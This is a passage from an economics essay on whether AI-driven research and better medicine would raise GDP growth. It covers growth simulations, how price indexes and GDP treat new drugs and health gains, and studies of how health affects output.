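| Hundredfold | 17% | 74% | 298% |

Even with Erdil and Barnett's own elasticity of 0.12, research has about three and a half times the effect that its size suggests, and with the higher figure of 0.3 it has almost nine times the effect. If a tenfold increase in research took 30 years to have its full effect, it would raise annual growth by about 0.9 percentage points with the lower elasticity and 2.3 points with the higher one. The gains in the table are level effects, so growth would slow afterwards unless research kept increasing.

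### Why research may matter more, or less

The 20 per cent figure understates the contribution of research because it leaves out the investment that higher productivity encourages. With this investment included, a rise in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by that rise divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.6, the 0.4 points from R&D become about 0.67 points, or 35 per cent of labour productivity growth.

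Some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to better management or the spread of knowledge also began as research, often in other countries. They accept that the data may understate spillovers, but think it is hard to attribute most growth to research because TFP varies between places and over time for many other reasons. Those reasons are a good explanation of why some countries are richer than others at a given time, but they explain less well how the richest countries could have kept growing for a century without new ideas, since buying more of the same machines brings diminishing returns.

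Ability may also matter more in research than in most other work. A field advances through its best ideas, and an exceptional scientist can contribute as much as many average ones, whereas an exceptional bus driver carries no more passengers than a good one. AI that was better than the best scientists might therefore achieve more than historical elasticities suggest, because those reflect hiring more people of ordinary human ability. However, better ideas would still help only as fast as laboratories could test them.

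Evidence on how AI changes the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the volume of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. Another study found that basic research on proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold 2 increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already available.

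In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI could make research less adventurous. AI helps firms combine ideas from distant fields, but it helps their rivals too, so each breakthrough is profitable for a shorter time. Once AI does a large enough share of research tasks, firms may turn to small, safe improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster in the model because innovations arrive more often. But if useful spillovers tend to come from unusual combinations, such as astronomy and medical screening, ten times as much research could bring less than ten times the benefit to other sectors.

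Critics of Erdil and Barnett also point out that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. This is a strong reason to value medical research, but not evidence that such research would speed up economic growth.

### Simulations of research and automation

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens when AI automates research and the rest of the economy together, which past data cannot show. The simulation extends their model of complementary tasks to the production of ideas as well as goods, with a constant share of output spent on research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research and leads to more ideas.

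This loop is slower because weak links hold back output and new ideas become harder to find. In the simulation, keeping the stock of ideas growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research each time the stock doubles.

Jones and Tonetti run the simulation with two sets of numbers. In one scenario, the whole US business sector continues its historical pattern, and in the other, the entire economy behaves like the computer industry.

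| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | growth of 19% a year, reached very slowly | infinite income by around 2060 |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than with constant growth if past patterns continue. The results hardly change over the next 75 years if people will always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, but in the very long run growth then falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

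The computing case starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the historical rate, so it describes an economy that has already changed a great deal. The results are also preliminary. Jones presented newer figures in May 2026, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the computing case and 2.6 per cent instead of the earlier 2.5 per cent in the other case.

The difference between the two cases depends mainly on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). When total output grows by 1 per cent, it pays for research that eventually raises income per person by Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is weaker than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, each round is stronger and growth explodes. Φ is the product of two effects:

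Φ = r × v.

Here r is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research increases by 1 per cent, and v is the percentage by which income per person rises when the stock of ideas increases by 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti set r at one third, based on the same study by Bloom and colleagues that implies an elasticity of 0.3. Under their other assumptions, v is about 2.9 if past patterns continue and 6.2 if the economy behaves like computing. Φ is therefore 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second.

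### Objections to the simulations

Coey doubts that r would stay the same, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. The simulation is sensitive to r. If r rose from one third to one half, Φ would be about 1.43 and growth would eventually explode, even if automation continued as in the past.

It could still take a very long time. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years until an explosion:

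1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

With Φ at 1.43 and initial growth of 2 per cent, the formula puts the explosion almost 120 years away. That is probably too soon, because in the computing case the formula gives 23 years while the full simulation takes about 40. Making research more productive in general could therefore transform the economy in the distant future without changing growth much in the next few decades.

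If Coey's other objections are right, faster growth could come sooner than in the simulation. In the simulation, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever bottleneck costs them most. The simulation also leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow through investment much faster than the human population. They would relieve bottlenecks in office work first. It is less clear how quickly directed research could remove physical bottlenecks, since companies have wanted capable robots for decades.

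Bayesian Investor predicts that by around the end of this decade those robots will do general work as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring old buildings and caring for patients with dementia for several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and points out that most of the simulation's data are too old to show the effects of general-purpose AI.

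Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once a shortage of people no longer limits growth. This is overstated, because a shortage of energy or minerals would limit growth in the same way. But countries can build power stations faster than they can raise and train workers, so growth could still be much higher than today.

AI that improves AI research could also produce broad gains. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if these links, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite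 growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

The gap between six years and about 40 shows how much these simulations depend on assumptions about the pace of automation and the strength of links between fields. Neither simulation models AI that speeds up only chemistry or drug discovery. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it cannot be automated separately. Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts with software research, which can improve the AI that every other field uses.

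### Which kinds of research escape the limit

Bontadini and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes technologies used in many industries from new methods of inventing things. Steam power belongs only to the first group. Hybrid corn, a method of breeding better varieties for particular places, belongs only to the second because it helped only farming. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, belongs to both, but a narrow scientific tool that finds drug molecules is more like hybrid corn.

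Suppose a tool makes research ten times as productive in a field that does a tenth of all R&D. If the field has average spillovers, its elasticity is 0.012 or 0.03, a tenth of the figure for R&D as a whole. By a rough calculation, output would eventually rise by 2.8 or 7 per cent, which over 30 years would add about 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Speeding up all R&D tenfold would add 0.9 or 2.3 points a year.

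In this calculation, the effect depends on the field's share of research rather than its share of sales. Spillovers increase the effect, but it is still fairly small for a small field. Discoveries in this field would need spillovers ten times the average to have as large an effect as speeding up all R&D.

Faster drug discovery is unlikely to exceed the sector-size limit by much unless the methods also work in other fields or healthier people produce considerably more. New materials can exceed it if they change how the industries that use them operate. A battery that costs half as much but goes into the same phones and cars saves people money, and its economic effect is roughly proportional to battery sales. If it is also light enough to power aircraft and cheap enough to store solar energy for the winter, other industries can reorganise around it, and total spending on batteries may rise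 even as they become cheaper.

The clearest exception is AI that speeds up research in most fields, including the experiments and engineering that turn ideas into products. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, that could add several percentage points to annual growth. But AI that could do all this could probably do much of the economy's other work too, and would no longer be a narrow scientific tool.

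## What GDP counts when a medicine improves

Faster drug discovery does little for other industries, so most of its benefit must be in medicine. The share of that benefit counted in GDP depends on how statisticians treat a drug at each stage of its life cycle.

### From the laboratory to the generic copy

GDP includes what a company spends on research while it is developing a drug. According to the National Science Board's *R&D in the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2018), US statisticians treated a firm's R&D as a running cost, like electricity, until July 2013, so it did not count as final output. They now treat it as investment, like a new factory.

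Companies rarely sell their research, so it usually has no market price. The Bureau of Economic Analysis instead values it at what it cost to produce. A laboratory that uses AI to make ten times as many discoveries on the same budget therefore adds no more to nominal GDP than before. If AI lets a company halve its research budget, measured investment falls.

An invented example illustrates the next stages. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease that requires $20,000 of hospital care per person each year. A new drug replaces nine-tenths of this care. It costs $500 per patient to make, but the company charges $15,000 until its patent expires and generic copies bring the price down to $500. Suppose also that the staff and supplies no longer needed for the disease produce other things of equal value, and that all other prices stay the same.

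| $ million a year | Hospital care only | Drug under patent | Generic drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care for the disease | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Drug | 0 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Total spending on the disease | 2,000 | 1,700 | 250 |
| Extra output elsewhere | 0 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Total at current prices | 2,000 | 3,450 | 2,000 |
| Total real output, official method | 2,000 | 3,450 | 3,450 |

Spending on the disease eventually falls by 87.5 per cent. When the generic arrives, nominal output drops by $1,450 million, which is the profit the company used to make. Real output does not drop, because patients take as many pills as before and the price index falls along with spending. Real output would rise if the lower price allowed more people to take the drug.

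In this example, real output rises when the drug is launched, and most of the gain appears outside medicine. Output within medicine seems to shrink by 15 per cent because $1,500 million of drugs replaces $1,800 million of hospital care.

The official method still misses part of the gain. People get the same treatment as before plus $1,750 million of other goods and services, but recorded output rises by only $1,450 million. The missing $300 million is the amount saved when the cost of treating each patient falls from $20,000 to $17,000. The method misses this saving because statisticians use separate price indexes for hospital care and drugs, and neither index falls when patients switch from one to the other.

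### Price indexes for drugs and hospitals

The generic stage of the example holds only if the price index treats the generic as a cheaper version of the same drug. If the index treated the two as different products, real output would also fall by the $1,450 million.

US statisticians do count the price cut. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, the bureau's staff choose one of the last 20 prescriptions filled by a pharmacy and track the total that the patient and insurer pay for it. About six months after a brand-name drug loses its patent, they choose again between the brand and its generic copies, based on how many prescriptions each has sold. If they pick a generic, they count the whole price difference as a price cut in the index.

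If generics have taken 90 per cent of the market in the example, the average price is $1,950, or 13 per cent of the old one, and the price index for this drug also falls to about 13 per cent of its old level. During the six-month wait, spending falls but the index does not, so real output appears to drop.

Swenson (2026), in *Biden's favor to Trump on cheaper drug prices*, reports that the official index of drug prices fell 3.1 per cent in the year to July 2026, the steepest fall since 1963. Drug pricing experts pointed to generics, biosimilars (similar copies of drugs made from living cells) and lower prices that Medicare had negotiated. If spending on retail drugs had stayed constant, a fall of this size would have added about 0.05 percentage points to real GDP growth. But if people buy the same number of pills at a lower price, spending falls by the same percentage as the price, and the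 discount adds nothing to real GDP growth.

New drugs are harder to account for in a price index than copies of existing ones. *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 2001) describes three methods that the Bureau of Labor Statistics used for new products. It could treat the new product as equivalent to an old one and count any difference in price as a price change. It could adjust for the difference in quality, which it rarely did because quality is hard to measure. Or it could link the new product into the index by assuming that its quality-adjusted price had changed by as much as other prices in the category. With linking, a drug can be far better value than the treatment it replaces without lowering the index.

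For hospitals, the index tracks the price of a visit for a particular service and diagnosis. If surgeons save more lives with the same operation at the same price, measured output does not change. Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*, note that US agencies adjust the prices of computers and smartphones for quality, but not the prices of health care.

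Some errors make output look too high. Frank and Hicks found that the drug index leaves out expensive specialty drugs that patients get outside retail pharmacies. They estimate that the index therefore understated overall drug inflation by just under 0.75 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2019. Using it to adjust all drug spending for inflation would overstate real output growth.

### Heart attacks

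The best-known attempt to include better health in a price index is a study of heart attacks. In *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998), Cutler, McClellan and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted cost of treating them had fallen by about 1 per cent a year relative to general inflation. Their 2001 study added later data and a measure of quality of life.

The study used records of nearly all Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1984 and 1994, some 225,000 a year, and detailed bills from one teaching hospital. In 1991 dollars, the average cost of treatment rose from about $11,500 to $18,200. Most of the increase came from more intensive treatment rather than higher prices for the same treatment. In the mid-1980s about a tenth of the elderly patients had a major heart procedure, such as bypass surgery, but a decade later nearly half did.

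The measured price change depends on what the index prices, as the results from the 2001 study show.

| What the index prices | Annual change after general inflation |
|---|---|
| All medical care, official consumer price index | +3.4% |
| Hospital services for a heart attack, list fixed in the first year | +2.8% |
| Hospital services for a heart attack, list updated every year | +0.7% |
| Whole treatments, such as a bypass operation, updated every year | +1.7% |
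| Cost of living for a patient, allowing for longer life | −1.5% |

For the last row, Cutler and colleagues estimated that life expectancy after a heart attack had risen from five years to six. They valued a year of life at $25,000, below the usual estimates of $75,000 to $150,000, because the patients were old and often in poor health. After discounting, the extra life was worth $21,597, while the extra treatment cost $6,682, so each patient was $14,915 better off. They divided this gain by $107,000, the cost of supporting an elderly person for the original five years, to get a fall of about 14 per cent over the decade, or 1.5 per cent a year.

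The direction of this result is much more reliable than its size. Valuing a year of life at $10,000 instead would make the annual fall in the price index 0.2 per cent, and $100,000 would make it 13.7 per cent. The size depends just as much on what the gain is divided by. Dividing it by the original cost of treatment, instead of the cost of supporting the patient, would have made the index negative, because the extra life was worth more than the entire cost of treatment in 1994.

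The longer lives might also have had causes other than medicine. According to a review of clinical trials cited in the 2001 study, changes in treatment accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack between 1975 and 1995. Aspirin was one of the drugs that helped most, but it costs almost nothing, so its sales greatly understate its contribution to survival.

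### Treating each disease as an industry

The US health care satellite account, now called the Health Care Expenditure Statistics by Condition, applies part of this approach to about 260 medical conditions. A satellite account supplements GDP without changing it. This one defines the price as the cost of treating a patient with a condition for a year, and output as the number of patients. In the invented example above, output would stay at 100,000 treated patients, while the price would fall from $20,000 to $17,000 and then to $2,500. The account would therefore capture the $300 million that the official method misses.

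So far, though, the account makes medicine look less productive. Between 2000 and 2019, the account's price index for health care rose 1.4 per cent a year faster than general inflation, compared with 0.45 per cent for the official health index. When doctors adopt a better but more expensive treatment, the account treats the extra cost as a price increase because it does not yet measure the improvement in health.

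Ackley and colleagues add that improvement with a simple formula:

price index = (new cost − value of health gained) / old cost.

They illustrate it with Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug launched in 2014. Treatment with Sovaldi cost $105,488, against $81,211 for the older drug, interferon, so the price rose by 30 per cent before adjusting for quality. But patients could expect 9.4 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to a year in perfect health) instead of 8.28. Even at a low value of $50,000 a year, that gain was worth $56,000. Subtracting it from Sovaldi's price gives an index of (105,488 − 56,000) / 81,211, or 0.61, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 39 per cent.

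For US health care as a whole, they compare lifetime spending with life expectancy. With population health held constant and general inflation removed, lifetime spending per person rose from $512,877 in 2000 to $673,483 in 2019. Life expectancy rose by two years. They reduce this to 1.4 healthy years because people spend some of the extra time in poor health, then raise it to about 1.8 because they think obesity and drug abuse hid some of medicine's benefit. At $150,000 per healthy year, the gain was worth about $273,000, compared with $160,607 in additional spending.

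On these assumptions, quality-adjusted prices fell 1.3 per cent a year relative to general inflation. Productivity in health care grew 1.7 per cent a year, about ten times the official 0.16 per cent. Since health care is about 18 per cent of GDP, correcting the price index would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual GDP growth. The addition ranges from almost nothing to about 1.5 points across the assumptions that Ackley and colleagues consider.

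Other studies reach similar conclusions with different methods. One cited study followed 13 conditions and used published trials to measure how well treatments worked. Quality-adjusted prices rose for many of these conditions while the drugs were under patent, but the study projected large falls for 12 of the 13 once the patents expired.

An increase of 0.3 points would be large for national statistics, but it would not make slow growth explosive. Counting it would also change what GDP means. Under international standards, statisticians should measure what doctors and hospitals do, whereas these estimates value what happens to patients. Ackley and colleagues acknowledge this departure.

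### The price of light

Lighting is economists' classic example of a gain missing from the statistics. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself instead of the prices of lamps and fuel. He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since the early 1800s by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

The difference comes from efficiency. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's figures for the light each source produces per watt. An open fire produced 0.00235 lumens, an electric bulb in 1883 produced 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 produced 68.3. A price index that follows the cost of candles and then links in the cost of bulbs misses most of this improvement.

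The error is enormous for lighting but much smaller for the economy. According to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), one researcher found that the world has spent about 0.72 per cent of its GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, a 900- to 1,600-fold error in lighting understates total output by only about 5 per cent. Spread over nearly two centuries, this lowers measured growth by less than 0.03 percentage points a year. Equitable Growth puts the benefit of all progress in lighting since ancient Babylon at 90 per cent of income, but its own numbers work out to 9 per cent.

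The share may not stay constant. *Seven centuries of energy services* found that by 2000 light in Britain cost less than 1/3,000 of its 1800 price, and people used 6,500 times as much of it. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled at most, while GDP per person grew 15-fold, so lighting's share of British GDP must have fallen sharply.

The price index for lighting was badly wrong, but lighting is a small sector, so the resulting error in GDP was limited. GDP would miss a large gain only if price indexes were similarly wrong across much of the economy. If they were as wrong for 30 per cent of spending as they were for lighting, real output would be about eight or nine times higher than reported.

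### Would a wonder drug disappear from GDP?

In a 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued that GDP will miss much of AI's benefit because "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP". He notes that when drugs lose their patents, their prices fall towards the cost of making them. He imagines that by 2070 AI has helped create a drug that gives everyone a 100-year life in perfect health, and that automated factories make it using cheap fusion power. He thinks this drug would account for almost none of global GDP.

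Turner is right that the drug would have a tiny share of spending, and that making it even cheaper would add little to growth. But a falling share does not cancel growth already recorded. In the earlier example of a medical test that keeps getting cheaper, the test's share of spending fell from 10 to 3.2 per cent in five years. Chain-weighted real GDP still rose 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the test had grown no faster than everything else. The drug's contribution to real output also remains after its price falls from $15,000 to $500.

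His conclusion is much closer to the truth for a drug that is cheap at launch. Suppose the drug in the example had cost $500 when it first went on sale. Hospital care would have fallen by $1,800 million, replaced by $50 million of pills and $1,750 million of other goods. No price index would have changed, so real output would have stayed at $2,000 million. People would have had the same treatment and $1,750 million of extra goods, but GDP would not have risen.

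A drug that kept everyone healthy would make most health care unnecessary. If all the resources in US health care moved to other industries and were equally productive there, people could have about 22 per cent more of everything else. If the drug were cheap at launch, official statistics would show health output falling by as much as other output rose.

Few important drugs are that cheap when they first go on sale, because patents let companies charge enough to recover the cost of research. Such cheap new drugs could become more common if AI made research much cheaper, or if governments and charities paid for the research and let any manufacturer make the drugs.

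Turner also quotes the economist Martin Feldstein, who observed in 2017 that telecommunications' share of GDP had hardly changed despite huge improvements in phones. Feldstein concluded that low growth estimates did not reflect how much innovation had improved people's lives. His argument is about unmeasured quality and new products, and it would apply even if the sector's share had grown.

### Zero growth and abundance

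Coey (2025) agrees that the Baumol effect can reduce growth to zero as spending moves to sectors that never improve, but says people could still become "massively richer".

His simplest example has two goods, houses and computer code, which people want in equal numbers. Half the workers build houses and half write code. Programmers then become ever more productive, while builders do not improve. Workers gradually move to building until almost everyone builds houses and a few people write all the code. The economy then has twice as many houses and twice as much useful code as at the start, and it stops growing.

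People in this example become twice as well off, which is the most they can gain. Real GDP also doubles, so it captures the full improvement. As Coey argues, we can infer little about living standards from the final growth rate of zero, but the total growth up to that point measures the improvement correctly.

The gain can be much larger if people are more willing to substitute one good for another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.9 instead of zero, output could rise about 1,000-fold before growth stopped, although for a sector that starts with 2 per cent of spending, the limit is only 22 per cent, as calculated earlier. An economy can therefore have both abundance and zero growth, but only after a period of growth that correctly measured GDP would include.

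Coey anticipates this reply in a footnote. He says total growth tracks welfare only if, at given prices, people would divide their spending the same way whatever their income. He also notes that GDP may miss new goods and improvements in quality.

GDP growth could understate the benefit of cheaper medicine if people later spend a larger share of their income on it. Suppose people spend 2 per cent of their income on medicine while they are poor and 20 per cent once they are rich, and these shares do not respond to the price. If medicine becomes ten times cheaper while they are poor, real GDP rises by 4.7 per cent. Once they are rich, they would need 58 per cent more income to live equally well at the old prices. GDP growth would include only the 4.7 per cent gain, because it used the spending shares at the time the price fell.

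### What could hide a large gain

A shrinking share of spending cannot hide a large benefit from GDP, but four other causes can.

| Cause | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Unmeasured quality | The same operation costs as much as before but saves more patients |
| New goods | A cheap pill replaces hospital care as soon as it goes on sale |
| Changing preferences | People care more about health as they become richer |
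| Benefits without a price | A patient's relatives no longer have to provide unpaid care |

A drug's unpriced benefits can be worth more than its sales. If each of the 100,000 patients in the example had needed ten hours of unpaid care a week, a cure would save their families 52 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $1 billion, four times what the country would spend on the disease after generics arrived. GDP would include that value only to the extent that relatives used the time for paid work.

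Better health accounts would still leave some problems unsolved. The US satellite account measures output by the number of patients treated, so a vaccine that eliminated a disease would reduce measured output for that disease to zero.

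## Whether better health raises economic output

Medicine can also raise GDP through the people it treats. Someone who recovers from an illness may return to a job in any industry, and statisticians count the extra output there, regardless of how they account for the drug's price. If this effect is large, medical research could add far more to growth than one would expect from drug sales.

### Routes from health to output

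Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson list several ways poor health lowers output in *Disease and Development in Historical Perspective*. Sick people miss work and have less energy on the job. People who expect to die young have less reason to invest in education, and sick children learn less at school. Longer lives also give people a reason to save more for retirement, and those savings can pay for new machines and buildings.

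Preventing deaths also increases the population, so total GDP and GDP per person can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country has 1,000 people, 500 of whom work and each produce $100,000 a year. The table shows three possible effects of better medicine, assuming the country buys enough equipment for any new workers.

| | Population | Workers | Total GDP | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
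| Before | 1,000 | 500 | $50.0 million | $50,000 |
| Ten more retired people survive | 1,010 | 500 | $50.0 million | $49,505 |
| Ten more workers survive | 1,010 | 510 | $51.0 million | $50,495 |
| Ten people too ill to work return to their jobs | 1,000 | 510 | $51.0 million | $51,000 |

Returning ill people to work raises GDP per person twice as much as saving the same number of workers' lives. Saving retired people's lives lowers GDP per person slightly, even though the extra years may be worth a great deal to them.

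In rich countries most deaths come after working age. About three-quarters of Americans who die are 65 or older, so a cure for a major fatal disease would mostly have the effect shown in the second row. It could still add to output if healthier people retired later or if relatives who had been caring for them took jobs.

### More people sharing the same land

A larger population also has to share the country's land and, for a while, its existing buildings and machines. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, use a standard growth model to show when this outweighs the benefits of better health. Output is

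Y = (A × H)ᵃ × Kᵇ × L^(1−a−b),

where A is productivity, H is labour adjusted for skill, K is capital and L is land. The exponents are the shares of national income that go to labour, capital and land. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy makes each worker g per cent more productive and increases the population by n per cent. If capital and land stay fixed, income per person changes by about

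a × g − (1 − a) × n per cent.

Once investment has caught up with the larger population, the change is

(a × g − (1 − a − b) × n) / (1 − b) per cent.

The same improvement in health can make one country poorer per person and another richer. If g is 1 and n is 1.7, income per person in a farming country where labour, capital and land each earn a third of income falls by 0.8 per cent at first, and is still 0.35 per cent lower after investment catches up. In an industrial country where labour earns 60 per cent, capital 40 per cent and land almost nothing, income per person falls by less than 0.1 per cent at first and ends up 1 per cent higher.

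### The medical advances of the 1940s

Healthier countries are usually richer, but this does not show that health made them rich, because higher income also improves health. In the model in *The Medical Expansion, Life Expectancy, and Endogenous Directed Technical Change* (Huetsch, Krueger and Ludwig, 2026), people start to live longer when rising incomes let them afford basic health goods.

Acemoglu and Johnson studied improvements in health from the 1940s that had little to do with a country's own economy. Penicillin and streptomycin made pneumonia and tuberculosis treatable, a vaccine against yellow fever became widely available, and the insecticide DDT killed the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Most of the new drugs and chemicals had reached almost every country by 1950. Health improved most in countries where these diseases had killed many people.

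To use this pattern, Acemoglu and Johnson calculated a measure they call predicted mortality. They added up each country's 1940 death rates from 15 infectious diseases, setting the rate for each disease to zero in every country after a worldwide breakthrough against it. For example, a country with 200 tuberculosis deaths per 100,000 people in 1940 keeps those 200 in its total until streptomycin appears and has none afterwards, however well its doctors used the drug. They used predicted mortality as an instrument, meaning a variable that changes life expectancy and should affect income only through life expectancy.

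The main sample had 47 countries in western Europe, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. It left out Africa, which had no reliable life expectancy figures for 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, predicted mortality fell by an average of 470 annual deaths per 100,000 people. That fall accounts for about 10.5 years of the 17-year rise in average life expectancy.

The next table shows the estimated effects of a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

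| Effect on | 1940–80 | 1940–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +1.67% (0.50) | +1.96% (0.53) |
| Total GDP | +0.32% (0.84) | +0.42% (0.52) |
| GDP per person | −1.32% (0.56) | −1.51% (0.57) |
| GDP per person of working age | −1.35% (0.63) | −1.62% (0.54) |

According to the 1940–80 estimates, an extra 10 per cent rise in life expectancy left a country with about 17 per cent more people, 3 per cent more output and 12 per cent less output per person than it would otherwise have had. A larger number of children does not explain the lower output per person, because output per person of working age was lower by just as much.

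These countries still became richer in absolute terms. In the countries that were poor in 1940, average life expectancy rose from 41 to 62 by 1980 and GDP per person grew about 2.3-fold. In those that were already rich, life expectancy rose from 65 to 74 and GDP per person grew about 2.6-fold. The gap in life expectancy halved, but the gap in income did not narrow. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the health campaigns still greatly benefited the people whose lives they saved.

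The size of the fall is hard to explain. The growth model produces a drop of 1.3 per cent only if land earns about a third of national income and better health adds nothing to productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that a third is a large share for land and that something outside the model may have contributed to the fall.

### The dispute over initial health

In *Disease and Development Revisited* (2013; final version 2014), Bloom, Canning and Fink explain the same data differently. They argue that countries that were healthy in 1940 grew faster afterwards because healthy children become productive adults decades later. Those countries also had the least room for further gains in life expectancy. Poor health in 1940 would then explain why large health gains and slow growth occurred together.

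They tested this by adding life expectancy in 1940 to the analysis. In an ordinary regression, this changed the estimated effect of a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy on GDP per person from −1.1 per cent to +3.7 per cent. But life expectancy in 1940 and its later growth have a correlation of −0.97, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

Predicted mortality could not solve the problem, because it too is largely a measure of health in 1940. When initial life expectancy was included, the instrument barely predicted later gains in life expectancy, and the estimated effect became −22 per cent with a standard error of 81, which is too imprecise to be informative. Bloom and colleagues' positive estimate implies that one more year of life expectancy raises income by 5 to 15 per cent over 60 years, but they do not claim that it is causal either. They suspect that some of it reflects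 education or other advantages of healthier countries.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in a reply also called *Disease and Development*, made three further checks:

- They controlled for life expectancy in 1900, which is less closely tied to predicted mortality than the 1940 figure. The effect on GDP per person was −0.10 per cent for 1940–80 and −0.93 per cent for 1940–2000.
- They estimated their critics' own equation with a method that can separate the two health variables. The effects were −1.26 and −1.55 per cent, close to the original results.
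- They took the delayed benefit of good health from studies of individuals instead of estimating it. Those studies suggest that raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 eventually raises GDP per person by 15 per cent, or 25 per cent at most. Even after allowing for a benefit slightly larger than that, they found no positive effect.

For 1940–80, the first check is weaker support than they suggest. The standard error is 0.42, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.7. A 15 per cent gain from 20 more years of life corresponds to an effect of about +0.34, well inside that range. The estimate for 1940–2000 is stronger evidence because its range ends at about +0.04, which excludes a gain of this size.

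Later studies are similarly divided. *The Rise of Life Expectancy and Economic Growth in the 20th Century* also used mid-century medical advances and found slower growth in GDP per person, even after controlling for initial life expectancy. *Mortality, morbidity and economic growth* (Rocco, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2021) used data from 135 countries between 1990 and 2014 and found that reducing death and disability moderately raised growth per person. *Health and economic growth* (Sharma, 2018) found a positive effect in 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2013.

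The growth model fits both sets of results. Land matters less in industrial economies, and a country where few people die young gains few extra people from better medicine. The results from the 1940s are therefore good evidence against the idea that saving lives quickly makes poor farming countries richer per person, but they are an unreliable guide to what new drugs would do in a rich country today.

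### Studies of individual workers

Studies that follow individuals mostly find that better health raises earnings. *Impact of a TB epidemic on worker and firm productivity* cites a recent review that found this pattern for conditions ranging from chronic disease to mental illness.

Some of the largest effects come from treating HIV. Thirumurthy, Graff Zivin and Goldstein (2008) followed patients in western Kenya as they started antiretroviral drugs, and used a sample of other local households to account for seasonal changes in work. Within six months, patients were 20 per cent more likely to be working and worked 35 per cent more hours a week. Many would have died or become too ill to work without the drugs, so the full benefit was larger.

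Treating disease in children can raise their earnings decades later. Around 1910, about 40 per cent of school-age children in the American South had hookworm, a parasite that causes anaemia, and John D. Rockefeller funded a campaign that treated them. The economist Hoyt Bleakley compared areas with high and low infection rates before and after the campaign. School attendance rose most where hookworm had been most common, and the results imply that infection throughout childhood had cut adult earnings by roughly 40 per cent.

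A trial in Kenya gave free deworming drugs to pupils at 75 schools but began treatment at some schools two or three years before others. Twenty years later, former pupils of the schools treated first earned about 13 per cent more per hour than those from the other schools, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

These findings do not contradict Acemoglu and Johnson's. A study that compares workers within one economy measures how much more a healthy person produces, but not what happens when millions more people need land and equipment. The type of disease also matters. Treating hookworm, which weakens many people but kills few, raises productivity without adding much to the population. Tuberculosis and pneumonia killed huge numbers of people, so controlling them increased the population much more.

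*Health and Economic Growth* (Bloom, Canning and colleagues, 2022) estimates the direct effect of health on productivity using data for 133 countries from 1965 to 2015. It holds education and physical capital constant to match studies of individuals, which leave out the effects of health on schooling and saving. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of 15-year-olds who survive to 60 was associated with 10.6 per cent higher labour productivity. Earlier calculations based on studies of individuals gave 6.7 or 13.4 per cent, depending on the studies used.

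This estimate gives a rough idea of how much rich countries could still gain. Their adult survival rate rose from 84 per cent in 1970 to 92 per cent in 2015, which would have raised productivity by about 8.5 per cent, or a little under 0.2 percentage points a year. If medicine prevented every remaining death between the ages of 15 and 60, and people's health at work improved to match, productivity would rise by about another 8.5 per cent. Spread over 20 years, that would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, with no further increase after that.

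The estimate could be too low, because survival rates barely reflect conditions such as back pain and depression, which keep many people from working but kill few of them. It also leaves out anyone over 60 who would choose to keep working. Even if the true gain were twice as large, it would add less than one percentage point a year for two decades.

### Covid-19 vaccines

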